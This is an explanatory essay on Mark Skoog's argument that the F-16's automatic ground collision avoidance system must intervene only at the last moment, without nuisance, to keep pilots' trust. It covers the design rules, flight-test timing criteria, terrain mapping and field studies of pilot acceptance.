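# Mark Skoog on nuisance-free intervention and pilot trust in automation

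## Why Skoog says safety automation must not interrupt without cause

Mark Skoog is an engineer who worked for the US Air Force and then for NASA on systems that take control of an aircraft to prevent collisions. The best known is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which the Air Force began installing in its F-16 fighters in late 2014. When a collision with the ground is imminent, Auto-GCAS takes control from the pilot, flies the aircraft clear and returns control. Skoog argues that pilots will accept such a system only if it acts at the last moment and never without cause, because they will turn off a system that interrupts them needlessly and lose its protection.

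Skoog investigated crash sites in the 1980s, and *Mark Skoog*, a profile from the Service to America Medals, an awards programme for federal employees, traces his interest in ground collisions to that work. By 1998 he was the Air Force's test director for the AFTI (Advanced Fighter Technology Integration) F-16, an experimental fighter used to test automatic manoeuvring. He later moved to NASA's flight research centre in Edwards, California, now named Armstrong, where he managed a collision avoidance project and then became principal investigator for autonomy. In his slides *Trustworthy Autonomy*, he also listed a Defense Department post as technical lead for automatic collision avoidance. In February 2022 Jump Aero, a company designing an aircraft to carry first responders to emergencies, announced that he had joined its advisory board. He called its plans "an appealing early commercialization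 pathway" for the technologies he had spent most of his career on, which appears to be his latest public statement on the subject.

Skoog kept work on Auto-GCAS going for decades and got the system into service. Once, when the money had run out, he persuaded Sweden to back it. He did not invent it, and accounts differ on who did. The medal profile attributes the idea to Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article, credits five computer scientists at the Air Force Research Laboratory.

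### Crashes in working aircraft

Auto-GCAS addresses one kind of accident, controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), in which a pilot who does not see the danger or cannot respond to it flies a working aircraft into the ground. Some pilots lose the horizon at night and believe their wings are level while the nose drops. Others are looking over a shoulder to see where a bomb lands, or are unconscious because a hard turn at several times the force of gravity (several g) has drained blood from the brain. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account on the reference site f-16.net of the 1998 AFTI F-16 tests, describes a test pilot setting out to re-enact accidents of all these kinds.

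CFIT was the leading cause of death in US Air Force fighters and accounted for a quarter of the fighters destroyed over forty years, according to Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*. For the F-16 alone, Weber, writing for the Air Force Research Laboratory, puts its share of pilot deaths at 75 percent. (The magazine article Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* has Skoog calling it the second-largest cause of F-16 fatalities. Griffin and colleagues rank it second for accidents and first for deaths, so the magazine may have crossed the two.)

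A computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. The system intervenes only when that path touches the ground. The flight controls then roll the aircraft to wings-level and pull up at about 5 g, a manoeuvre engineers call a fly-up.

### Why warnings failed

Skoog's argument begins with earlier warning systems. He told Plane & Pilot that F-16s carried as many as six separate terrain warning systems and still flew into the ground. After one or two false warnings, he said, "the pilots turned the system off or tuned it out." When a real warning came, the pilots did not react in time.

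The warnings he calls false were what engineers call nuisance activations, which are warnings or takeovers that the situation did not call for, by a system working as designed. Warning systems are prone to them because a pilot needs time to hear a warning, understand it and move the stick, so it must sound some time before the last possible recovery. Better engineering can only partly remove this problem. Fighter pilots on a low-level run deliberately spend much of the flight inside that margin. On a demonstration flight in 1998, the test pilot flew about 200 feet above the desert at more than 520 knots, crossing ridges upside down so that he could pull the nose down the far side. An alarm that allows for human reaction time will sound as readily for a competent pilot doing this as for a lost one about to crash. Coarse terrain maps made the nuisance warnings worse.

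Other accounts agree with his. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, called excessive nuisance warnings the main limitation of the technology and reported that pilots quickly learned to tune them out or turn the systems off. Griffin and colleagues likewise describe pilots learning to ignore the alarms. A former F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep remembers that the old system had its share of nuisance alarms and that, when it did work, its warnings usually came late or very low. All of this is testimony from people close to the aircraft, though, and Skoog gives no count of how many pilots turned the systems off.

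Distrust was only part of the problem, because some pilots missed warnings when they were overloaded, fixed on a target, disoriented or unconscious. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a student over Arizona in May 2016 who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. A cockpit voice called "altitude" and then "pull up", and his instructor radioed three times for him to recover, before Auto-GCAS recovered the aircraft. The student could not have responded to even a perfectly trusted alarm, so the case for automatic control does not rest on false alarms alone. Griffin and colleagues report that extra training did not prevent these crashes and that neither total nor recent flying experience influenced the rate, so the Air Force had no obvious alternative.

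Civil aviation has had a similar experience. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) found that the CFIT rate in light aircraft was still unacceptably high even with terrain warnings on board.

### From a late warning to an automatic recovery

If pilots reject alarms that come early, the system should wait longer before intervening. That requires an accurate terrain map, because errors in the height of a ridge force designers to add a safety margin, which makes the system intervene too early again. According to Plane & Pilot, each doubling of the map's resolution quadrupled the size of the database. Skoog's colleagues then devised a compression method that kept fine detail over rough country and much less over plains, shrinking the files by a factor of 2,000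 to 8,000. With that map and a model of how the aircraft manoeuvres, the system could wait until the last moment to intervene.

In a fighter, the last moment is too late for a pilot to take in a warning and fly the recovery, so the automation has to fly it. In Aviation Week's 2021 podcast *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass*, Skoog described a system that lets the pilot fly low-level missions free of nuisance. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system briefly locks the pilot out, performs the avoidance manoeuvre and immediately gives control back.

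Because the system acts so late, its recovery has to be violent and the pilot has to give up some authority. Skoog warned in 1998 that pilots would get their heads banged against the canopy, and said "there's no reason to be delicate about the roll." The test team at first let pilots override the autopilot at any time, because pilots insisted on final authority. They found that a 0.3-second override in the wrong direction could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. They therefore locked pilots out of roll and yaw during a fly-up, but pilots could still pull harder, or cancel the fly-up with a paddle switch on the stick or a 19-pound push.

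Skoog remembers the pilots as easy to persuade. He told Plane & Pilot they reasoned that anyone with only split seconds left had plainly misunderstood the situation, and said, "Take me out of the loop." He found flight-control specialists harder to persuade, because nobody had done such a thing before. But Sue Payton, a former assistant secretary of the Air Force, told Service to America Medals that pilots resisted at first because they did not want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts. Her account arguably fits Skoog's theory better than his own does, since he set out to remove the fear of needless interruption.

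### Three rules, in order

The designers turned this reasoning into three ranked rules. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, listed them as design criteria "in order of priority":

1. Do no harm. The system may manoeuvre the aircraft only with reasonable certainty that this will not make the situation worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot from performing the mission. Skoog's gloss on this is "nuisance free flight".
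3. Prevent collisions.

Amy Burns, a programme manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory, explained the first two rules in more detail in Shapiro's article. Harm includes throwing the aircraft out of controlled flight or exceeding the limits of the aircraft or pilot. Not interfering means the pilot can still fly low, use weapons against ground targets, dogfight and hold close formation.

Griffin and colleagues explain that a higher rule overrides a lower one, so the system goes inactive if preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission. By default, the system also does nothing when the data are not enough to establish that a takeover would help. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's guide to an open-source version, describes a case in which the software cannot verify an orientation sensor's reading. The system then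 inhibits itself, because a recovery based on a wrong reading could pull the aircraft into the ground. The version that flew in 1998 also went to standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear or opened the refuelling door.

The first two rules allow the system to act, even though, read literally, they would be best satisfied by a system that never did. The first rule requires reasonable certainty, which good data can provide, and a pilot a second from the ground has no mission left to interrupt. The ranking therefore matters mostly in doubtful cases, when a sensor is suspect or when the flight path could belong either to a pilot in trouble or to a skilled one flying with little margin. In those cases the designers chose to leave the pilot in control.

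The second rule has two wordings. Skoog's 2009 slides use "do not interfere" on one slide and "do not impede" on the next. Most later Air Force and Lockheed Martin documents use the first. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), which Skoog co-wrote, uses the second. The difference seems unimportant, because sources using either wording explain the rule as protecting the pilot's mission.

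It is less clear who first wrote the rules down. The 2009 slides present them as "findings" of 22 years of development on the AFTI F-16, a programme managed by the Air Force Research Laboratory and flown by more than 40 evaluation pilots, which suggests that they came from a team. *A System to Prevent Mid Air Collisions* (Swihart, Griffin and colleagues, 2003) had already required a sister system for air-to-air collisions to avoid nuisance and not to interfere with normal operation, but it did not set out a three-part ranking. The ranking may therefore date from between 2003 and 2009, or from earlier work that nobody wrote up in this form. Skoog's 1998 paper on nuisance criteria shows that he helped to develop the idea behind the second rule, and he is the first person on record presenting all three in order, but no source shows that he wrote them alone.

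### What ranking collisions last might cost

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the order of priorities places the system's primary task, avoiding collisions, below not interfering and not causing harm. This sounds perverse, since some pilots will presumably die whom a system that intervened more readily would have saved. That is a fair worry for any single flight with the system switched on, because the system can miss a crash under any condition that keeps it inactive.

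Turner, Lehmann and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft*, answer it for the air-to-air system, which has the same ranking. They argue from experience that partial protection pilots will accept and use is better than a design for complete protection that pilots will reject. They therefore accept real gaps in protection, such as leaving their system off while aircraft fly in close formation.

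An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose one system would stop 98 percent of impending crashes, but it interrupts so often that pilots have it switched off half the time. A second, more restrained system would stop only 90 percent, and pilots leave it on. If crashes threaten equally often whether the system is on or off, the protection that pilots actually get is the protection rate multiplied by the share of time the system is on:

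- eager system: 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49, or 49 percent
- restrained system: 0.90 × 1.00 = 0.90, or 90 percent

In this example, the eager system does better than the restrained one if pilots keep it on more than about 92 percent of the time (0.90 ÷ 0.98). Minor complaints and occasional switching off would therefore not be enough to justify the restrained design. The reply works only if pilots often switch the eager system off because of the nuisance.

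The argument also depends on pilots being free to switch the system off. Lyons and colleagues point out that F-16 pilots can. An air force that removed the switch would change the trade-off, but its pilots would then face needless 5 g pull-ups in the middle of missions. FAA VAIL Project adds that repeated nuisance fly-ups could distract or disorient a pilot, which would bring them under the first rule as well as the second.

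The assumption about when pilots switch off also matters, and it could be wrong in either direction. Nuisance is worst close to the ground, where the crashes also happen. Pilots who turned the eager system off only for low-level work would lose far more than half of its benefit, while those who turned it off only at safe heights would lose almost nothing.

The history of ignored warnings gives only indirect support to Skoog's argument about automatic systems, because a pilot cannot ignore an aircraft that rolls and pulls up by itself. Pilots could still switch such a system off. Skoog's evidence that they would comes from systems that only gave warnings, but the inference is reasonable because an unwanted takeover is much more intrusive than an unwanted voice in the headset.

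Ranking collision avoidance third may have sacrificed little protection in the F-16. Lyons and colleagues report that the designers of Auto-GCAS intended it to prevent up to 98 percent of the crashes in the historical record. The second and third rules hardly conflict if the system can wait until after any alert pilot would have pulled up and still keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

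## How flight tests set the moment of takeover

To build a system that acts only after an alert pilot would have pulled up, engineers first had to find out when alert pilots pull up. A joint US-Swedish programme measured this on the AFTI F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base between January and October 1997. The fullest public account is *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, a doctoral dissertation by an Air Force colonel, Suplisson (2015).

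### Flying at the ground until it felt too close

Several test pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. They pulled a trigger on the stick that set off the same automatic fly-up that Auto-GCAS would use, so only the timing varied. If a run had felt comfortable, the pilot repeated it from the same conditions to a lower altitude. The pilots rated their anxiety after each recovery. Lyons and colleagues explain that the rating showed whether a pilot had triggered the recovery sooner or later than intended.

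The team set the line between a nuisance and an acceptable recovery at 1.5 seconds of "Time Available", the time left before the automatic recovery could no longer clear the ground. An F-16 pilot could consider an earlier takeover a nuisance, so the designers allowed Auto-GCAS to act only after the 1.5-second point.

The 1.5 seconds between the two limits is the nuisance budget. Every error that could shift the takeover has to fit within it. Skoog later planned tests to measure three of these errors: those in the aircraft's position, the terrain map and the autopilot's flying.

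Huffman and colleagues wrote in 1998 that only one criterion could separate valid warnings from nuisances, and they showed how to apply it. The paper's date and authorship suggest that they meant this criterion.

The figure comes from a small group of test pilots in planned dives. Lyons and colleagues found that pilots add their own margin in turbulence, in poor visibility or when the aircraft's attitude is changing fast. This does little to weaken the criterion, because a pilot who pulls up earlier than the test pilots did will find the system even less intrusive. Front-line pilots who habitually pull up later than test pilots would be a bigger problem.

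### Why the engineers counted in seconds

According to Lyons and colleagues, earlier work had defined a nuisance by height above the ground. In the slides *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, Skoog (2009) wrote that "Time is a Better Metric than Distance" because time already accounts for dive angle, speed and the aircraft's performance.

A simplified calculation shows how the height a fighter loses in a pull-up depends on its dive angle. At a steady 400 knots (206 m a second), a 5 g pull gives about 4 g of net acceleration after subtracting roughly 1 g for gravity. The aircraft follows an arc with a radius of about 1,080 m, and the height it loses is that radius multiplied by (1 − the cosine of the dive angle). The calculation leaves out the roll and the time the pull takes to build up.

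| Dive angle | Sink rate | Height lost in the pull-up | Height added by starting 1.5 s early | Nuisance boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 18 m/s | 4 m | 27 m | 31 m |
| 30° | 103 m/s | 145 m | 154 m | 299 m |
| 60° | 178 m/s | 540 m | 267 m | 807 m |

A system that always took over at 300 m would suit the 30-degree dive. It would take over with more than 16 seconds to spare in the 5-degree dive, but 240 m too low to save the aircraft in the 60-degree dive.

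Some press accounts count the 1.5 seconds from impact. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which reposts an Aviation Week flight report, describes pilots pulling up about 1.5 seconds before they would hit the ground, and Amy Burns, the Air Force programme manager, gives the same timing in Air Force Magazine. Taken literally, this would be fatal in a steep dive, since the table shows that at 60 degrees the aircraft in the example has to start its pull-up 3 seconds before impact. The 1.5-second figure is correct when counted back from the last moment at which the aircraft can still recover.

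Skoog's team used the same measure of time to keep its own crews safe. For the flights that began in 2009, it planned to start with a margin of at least 4 seconds and reduce it to 3, 2 and then 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if the crew reached its comfort limit.

### Too late to warn, early enough to act

In the 30-degree dive, the pilot must start pulling up by 145 m to avoid the ground, and pilots would accept an interruption only below 299 m. If an unwary pilot takes 2 seconds to hear a warning, understand it and pull, the aircraft sinks 206 m in that time. The warning would therefore have to sound by 351 m, which is 52 m too early for pilots to accept. If designers delayed it to 299 m, the pilot would start pulling at 93 m, too low to recover.

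An automatic system doesn't have to allow for human reaction time. Burns said her team designed it to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left. In the example, it would start at between 171 and 227 m, well within the budget. In 1993 test reports, engineers on an earlier version had already noted that the automatic fly-up could start later than a manual one, which helped prevent nuisances.

The 2-second reaction time is an assumption, and the argument holds only if pilots take longer than 1.5 seconds to react. Some pilots are faster. In 1995 a fault in an experimental bombing system rolled the AFTI F-16 towards the ground from 500 feet, and the test pilot reacted only half a second after Auto-GCAS had begun to recover the aircraft. A warning at the nuisance boundary might well be enough for a pilot that alert, but the pilots who need one are usually less alert.

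Suplisson reports that even a half-second delay that day would have used another 475 feet of altitude and put the aircraft 185 feet below ground level. In a steady dive at the same speed and angle, an aircraft loses less than 90 feet in half a second. But this one was pulling 5 g towards the ground, so its descent was steepening. Straight-line calculations like those in the table can therefore badly understate the extra altitude a manoeuvring fighter loses because of a delay.

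Saab combined the two approaches in its Gripen fighter. A warning comes about 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before the automatic recovery, and the aircraft takes over if the pilot does nothing. Such a warning falls at or outside the nuisance boundary by the F-16 criterion, so the Swedish designers may have accepted some unwanted alarms. They could accept these because the automatic recovery still protects a pilot who ignores the alarm.

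### Aggressive and timely

Lyons and colleagues report that pilots accept a recovery if it is aggressive, using much of the aircraft's manoeuvring capability, and timely, starting late enough to avoid being a nuisance but early enough to clear the ground.

A gentle recovery is a nuisance even when the system delays it as long as it safely can. If the aircraft in the 30-degree dive pulled only 2 g, leaving about 1 g of net acceleration, it would lose 578 m of altitude and would have to start recovering 2.7 seconds before the nuisance boundary, when an alert pilot would still be planning to pull up later and harder.

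Lyons and colleagues, including Skoog, go further. They argue that the aggressive part of the criterion accounts for the differences between types of aircraft, so the timely part is the same for all of them and a single equation can approximate it. They give neither the equation nor the data behind it. Suplisson holds that the boundary for large military aircraft is unknown until someone runs similar flight tests on each type. Her view seems safer because, although Time Available corrects for how sharply an aircraft can pull up, the 1.5 seconds also reflects what F-16 test pilots were used to, and crews of transport aircraft may well want more.

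### From position fix to hand-back

The F-16's computer updates its predicted escape path twelve times a second. Position and velocity come from GPS and an inertial unit, which tracks the aircraft's movement from its accelerations. The designers avoided forward-looking radar because its emissions could reveal the fighter to an enemy. If the position data degrade too far, a monitor puts Auto-GCAS on standby.

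The prediction begins with a short delay, in which the aircraft carries on as it was going, then adds the roll and pull-up, and ends with a climb. According to Skoog, the 1998 version of the model also tracked fuel burned, the weight and drag of any weapons, and delays in the computer.

The software collects stored terrain heights from a fan-shaped area ahead of the aircraft, sorts them into bands by distance and keeps the highest point in each band. This gives the computer a side view of the ground that it can quickly compare with the escape path. The shortcut caused trouble in canyons, where the highest point might be on the wall beside the aircraft, and in early flight tests pilots could not fly as low as they wanted. Engineers added a check that detects deliberate low flying and narrows the fan. Suplisson notes that this reduced both nuisances and protection, so here the designers did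 give up some safety to interfere less with the pilot.

The recovery starts when the predicted path meets the side view of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the aircraft is banked more than 90 degrees, it rolls first and begins to pull as it passes 90. Otherwise it rolls and pulls at the same time. In 1998 the roll reached 180 degrees a second and the pull built up at about 4 g a second. Once the flight path pointed clear of the terrain, the system disengaged and a voice announced, "You got it!"

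Pilots can see a takeover coming. In the 1998 aircraft, two arrows called chevrons typically appeared on the head-up display (the glass in front of the pilot) 5 seconds before a fly-up. They moved towards each other and touched as the fly-up began. A flashing X and a spoken "Fly-up!" followed. The chevrons appear far outside the nuisance budget, but they are silent and leave the pilot in control.

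### Maps good enough to wait for

A budget of 1.5 seconds allows for little map error, because in the 5-degree dive it amounts to only 27 m (about 90 feet) of height. Suplisson reports that the older US military terrain database, assembled from surveys made in different decades, contained errors of hundreds of feet and in some places more than a thousand.

In February 2000, a radar on the Space Shuttle mapped 80 percent of the Earth's surface in about ten days, using the same method throughout. The production F-16 system uses a corrected version of that survey, which gives the height of the ground at points roughly 90 m apart.

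Skoog's colleagues devised a compression method for aircraft with little computer storage. It replaces the grid of terrain heights with flat tiles, each tilted to match the slope beneath it. Where a tile fits too badly, the software splits it in two and fits the tiles again. The method shrank the world map from about 400 gigabytes to 170 megabytes. Every tile lies above all the original heights it covers, so compression errors can make a recovery start slightly early but never late.

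In Plane & Pilot, Skoog describes this compression as the step that let the system wait before taking over. That may have been true for small aircraft, and NASA flew the compressed map on a phone aboard a small drone in 2012. The F-16 evidence suggests that accuracy mattered more than compression, since the production aircraft uses the ordinary grid of heights.

### The 1998 trials

The trials of the whole system came before the shuttle survey. *Results of a Joint US/Swedish Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System Program* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 1998) lists the partners as the US Air Force, NASA, Lockheed Martin, the Swedish defence procurement agency and Saab. In 29 flights, the team flew more than 350 test manoeuvres, including dives at the ground and at mountainsides, to find out whether the system could prevent the common kinds of crash and whether it would interfere with normal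 missions.

The best-described evidence of when the system takes over comes from a demonstration flight with an Aviation Week journalist in the back seat. On a run at 200 feet over desert ridges, with the system set to protect a floor 50 feet above the ground, the test pilot had no nuisance fly-ups. He also had none on a second run, at 100 to 150 feet and about 500 knots. The system pulled up when he then aimed the aircraft at the base of a lone mountain. With the floor raised to 200 feet, crossing a peak produced only a brief, mild bump.

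That result is impressive, but it comes from a single flight by a pilot who knew both the system and the route. He had also removed the chevrons from the display for the first low-level run to avoid distraction, so even a silent cue could be a nuisance. The article doesn't give the number of nuisance fly-ups across all 29 flights. The older maps were very accurate in some regions and poor in others, so success around Edwards did not guarantee success elsewhere.

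The flight also shows how late the system acted. To imitate a pilot who had blacked out, the test pilot let the nose drop until the aircraft was diving at 55 degrees and 530 knots towards an imaginary floor at 6,000 feet. The aircraft bottomed out 280 feet above that floor. At that speed and angle it was sinking about 730 feet a second, so the system had started the recovery a little under 0.4 seconds before the last possible moment. This agrees well with the range Burns gave years later.

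The imaginary floor was one of several precautions. *Testing of an Automatic, Low Altitude, All Terrain Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Fergione, Weigelt and colleagues, 1998) describes long preparations that included a mobile control room, where engineers watched the aircraft's speed and angles and could call off a run. They called one off on the same flight when a simulated bombing accident steepened to a 28-degree dive.

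### Who may override the recovery

So little time was left that a pilot's input on the stick became hazardous. The team learned this from 0.3-second overrides that lost the aircraft hundreds of feet.

In the 30-degree example, pausing the recovery for 0.3 seconds would lose about 100 feet. The larger losses suggest that a wrong input also undid part of the manoeuvre, which the autopilot then had to fly again. Because the system may start only 0.25 seconds before the last chance to recover, either a pause or a wrong input would be enough to make the aircraft hit the ground.

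Talks with F-22 test pilots also helped change the team's mind. The team locked out the roll and yaw inputs with which a disoriented pilot could most easily turn the lift away from the vertical, but still allowed a harder pull, which only shortens the recovery. A pilot can cancel a fly-up with a switch or a hard push. Both take deliberate effort, so a pilot can stop a recovery that is plainly wrong but is unlikely to spoil a good one by flinching.

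### The requirement as an equation

Engineers have since written "aggressive and timely" as mathematics. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, adopt two conditions from earlier work, and Suplisson's dissertation contains a nearly identical pair:

- Timely: the smallest value of |aircraft height − terrain height| during the recovery = the buffer height
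- Aggressive: at least one control stays at its maximum or minimum allowed value until the aircraft reaches its closest point to the ground

Under the first condition, the aircraft just touches the edge of the safety buffer. A recovery that leaves more room started too early, and one that leaves less started too late.

Altunkaya and Özkol wanted to meet these conditions without predicting an escape path many times a second, so they used a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive while the aircraft is above the buffer and reaches zero at its edge. The controller changes the pilot's commands only when they would make this quantity decrease too fast. They tuned the permitted rate of decrease to the aircraft's pitch, bank and speed so that the controller would step in late and hard. A second layer keeps the commands within limits on bank, g and angle of attack.

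Tests of the design used only a simulated F-16. It recovered from 849 of 850 randomly chosen dives, with no reported nuisance activations. Because no pilot flew or rated the system, the lack of nuisance activations means only that the recoveries met the mathematical definition.

The definition also differs slightly from the one pilots supplied in 1997, because its buffer is a height rather than a time. Suplisson used a 350-foot buffer in her simulations of large aircraft. The fighter in the table would descend 350 feet in about 1 second in the 30-degree dive and about 6 seconds in the 5-degree one. A recovery from the shallow dive could therefore satisfy the equation exactly and still begin more than four seconds before F-16 pilots would accept it.

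## What pilots reported and what happened in service

Researchers have studied pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS in two rounds. From 2012 to 2014 Nhut Ho, an engineering professor at California State University, Northridge, led a study of the people who had built and tested the system. Skoog co-wrote the papers on these test pilots and engineers. The Air Force Research Laboratory then began a field study of pilots in ordinary F-16 squadrons. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes the field study as a four-year project.

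### Test pilots and engineers

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots for 20 to 60 minutes each and searched the transcripts for common themes. They concluded that pilots trusted the system mainly because it had been shown to avoid false alarms. Its reliability in tests was the next most important factor, followed by the chevrons, which let pilots anticipate a fly-up, and a recovery manoeuvre much like the one pilots learn in training. The test pilots became much more accepting of the system once their worry about interference had subsided.

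The study by Lyons and colleagues supports Skoog more directly than any other. But they don't say how many pilots named each factor or how they ranked the factors, and their passage on false alarms mostly explains the 1.5-second criterion instead of reporting what pilots said about it.

Koltai, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, give more detail on what appear to be the same 15 pilots. All had flown with Auto-GCAS at least once and had worked with it for a median of 2.5 years. Eleven marked on a graph how much they trusted the system and how capable they thought it was, both at first and after gaining experience. They tended to start with less trust than the system's capability warranted and to end with only slightly less. The pilots called this remaining doubt healthy scepticism and said it was part of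 their training.

The same pilots rated on a ten-point scale how much automation they would accept. Most (64 percent) chose level 7, where the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Those with the least exposure to Auto-GCAS gave the lowest ratings. Experience may have made pilots more accepting of automation, or pilots who liked the system may have stayed with the programme longer. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that choosing people involved in the system's development may have biased the results in its favour, and that such interviews cannot establish causes.

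The companion study, *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014), surveyed 15 engineers and interviewed 12 of them. It also cites earlier data showing that even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to consistently begin a proper recovery, which supports the reaction time assumed in the case against warnings.

When the researchers asked the engineers to predict how far pilots would trust Auto-GCAS, one engineer marked two points on the graph, one for trust that the system would save the aircraft and one for trust that it would not interfere with the mission. A single trust rating combines the two, but Skoog's argument depends on separating them, because a pilot can believe that a system would save his life and still switch it off as a nuisance.

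### Who resisted, and why

Skoog recalls that pilots readily agreed to an automatic takeover and that flight-control specialists were harder to convince. But the paper he co-wrote with Lyons calls pilots' acceptance "an ongoing concern", because the system takes control away from them. In their 2017 slides, *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths*, military researchers Brill, Rupert and Swanberg write that Auto-GCAS "met fierce resistance from the pilot community". In Air University's *Performance Wing Team Researches Human Machine Trust*, Lyons says that pilots initially "did not really like" the idea.

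Skoog may be remembering different pilots. He worked with test pilots who flew the system and could see it improve, while most F-16 pilots knew it only by reputation, and some of that reputation was false. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that the system had failed on aircraft that crashed, but none of those aircraft carried it. They also met pilots who wrongly believed they had flown it.

Much of the reported resistance had little to do with nuisance. Some people in the Air Force held that "CFIT weeds out the weak", meaning that good pilots do not fly into the ground and so need no protection. Several test pilots thought Auto-GCAS would help their colleagues but did not mention their own safety. The test pilots also expected older pilots, including those now in senior posts, to be the slowest to trust it.

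The history in Niedober and colleagues suggests that money mattered at least as much as distrust in the long delay in fielding Auto-GCAS, which Brill and colleagues present as a case of distrust causing deaths. From 1985 to 1997 the Air Force developed the system only as a support tool for other tests, and by 1996 it had no funds left for further work. Progress came after May 2003, when the Secretary of Defense ordered the services to halve their accidents. A study in 2005 and 2006 found that fighters could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS. According to Air Combat Command, the study's author calculated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft. The Dutch aerospace research centre NLR also says that savings finally persuaded the Pentagon, and adds that early computers could not store enough data for the system to work on operational aircraft.

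### Trust in the squadrons

The Air Force began fitting Auto-GCAS to its newer F-16s in September 2014. One magazine dates its use in the field to 2010, but that date probably comes from the end of the research flights. Air Combat Command reports that those flights ended in autumn 2010, after 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. Tests of the F-16 production design began a year later, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the Warfighter Safe*, and engineers made small changes after 2010, partly to make nuisance interventions less likely.

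*Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three years of the field study, which ran from 2015 to 2018 and reached about 500 F-16 pilots. Skoog did not co-write the study's first-year paper, so the study tests his argument more independently than the earlier interviews did, although the Air Force was still studying its own system.

| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust in Auto-GCAS | Activation rate |
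|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, "moderate at best" | about 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | about 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | about 34% |

The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced at least one automatic fly-up.

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and many early errors made them unsure of it. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that pilots tended to blame faults on hardware. The researchers were surprised that pilots also said activations had not hurt the system's reputation. They say that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately, which is a more favorable summary of the first year than "moderate at best".

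Lyons attributes the later rise in trust mainly to performance, and above all to stories of pilots the system had saved. The tipping point was the cockpit video of a save involving a student, apparently the one who passed out over Arizona in 2016. Air Force Reserve Command reports that a pilot with the call sign Ocho, probably the same student, later visited the Edwards testers with his instructor. Pilots also grew familiar with the recovery manoeuvre because their training came to include a related system that lets a disoriented pilot trigger a recovery.

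*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) analyzed survey answers from 142 active-duty F-16 pilots using a standard model of technology acceptance, in which people use a tool if they find it useful and easy to use. It reports a strong relationship between how useful pilots found Auto-GCAS and how they used it, but only a medium-sized relationship between ease of use and usefulness. Pilots would presumably find a system less useful if it interrupted the mission, so the result fits Skoog's argument, but it fits equally well with pilots valuing the system because it saves lives.

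The field study complicates Skoog's account. Engineers had designed Auto-GCAS to be nuisance-free before it reached the squadrons, yet pilots trusted it only moderately in the first year. Their trust then rose as they saw the system work. Being nuisance-free was not enough, though it may have been necessary, since pilots would have had no saves to talk about if they had switched the system off. Some of the rise may come from changes in who took part. The number of pilots surveyed fell by almost half, and Lyons does not say whether the same pilots answered each year.

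### Fly-ups that pilots did not need

Some units flew with Auto-GCAS off in the first year, and others turned it off for formation flights. This is the closest the service record comes to the behaviour Skoog predicted. A test pilot quoted in *In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016) mentions a few unnecessary fly-ups caused by "formation interference", so pilots who switched the system off in formation had some reason to. Lyons does not say how many units kept it off or why, and early faults or unfamiliarity could explain some of these cases.

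Jaros, a retired F-16 pilot, interviewed current and former pilots and found none who disliked the system. One, from a squadron that tests equipment for the fleet, told him that its pilots had three nuisance fly-ups in 1,000 flying hours. At that low rate, a pilot who flew 200 hours a year would have one about every 20 months. This is the only published rate, and it comes from a single squadron's informal count.

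The same pilot said that in its early days the system drew many complaints about strafing, in which a pilot dives at a target, fires the gun and pulls out close to the ground. He explained that a pass flown slow and shallow, or above 500 knots and steep, would set off a fly-up, while a pass flown at the planned speed and angle would not. The pilot may well call such a fly-up a nuisance, but an engineer could answer that the pass was dangerous. Jaros describes an F-16 captain who died in June 2009 because he did not pull out of a night strafing dive in time. If designers had responded to the complaints by making the system more tolerant of such passes, they would have weakened it in one of the situations where pilots need it most.

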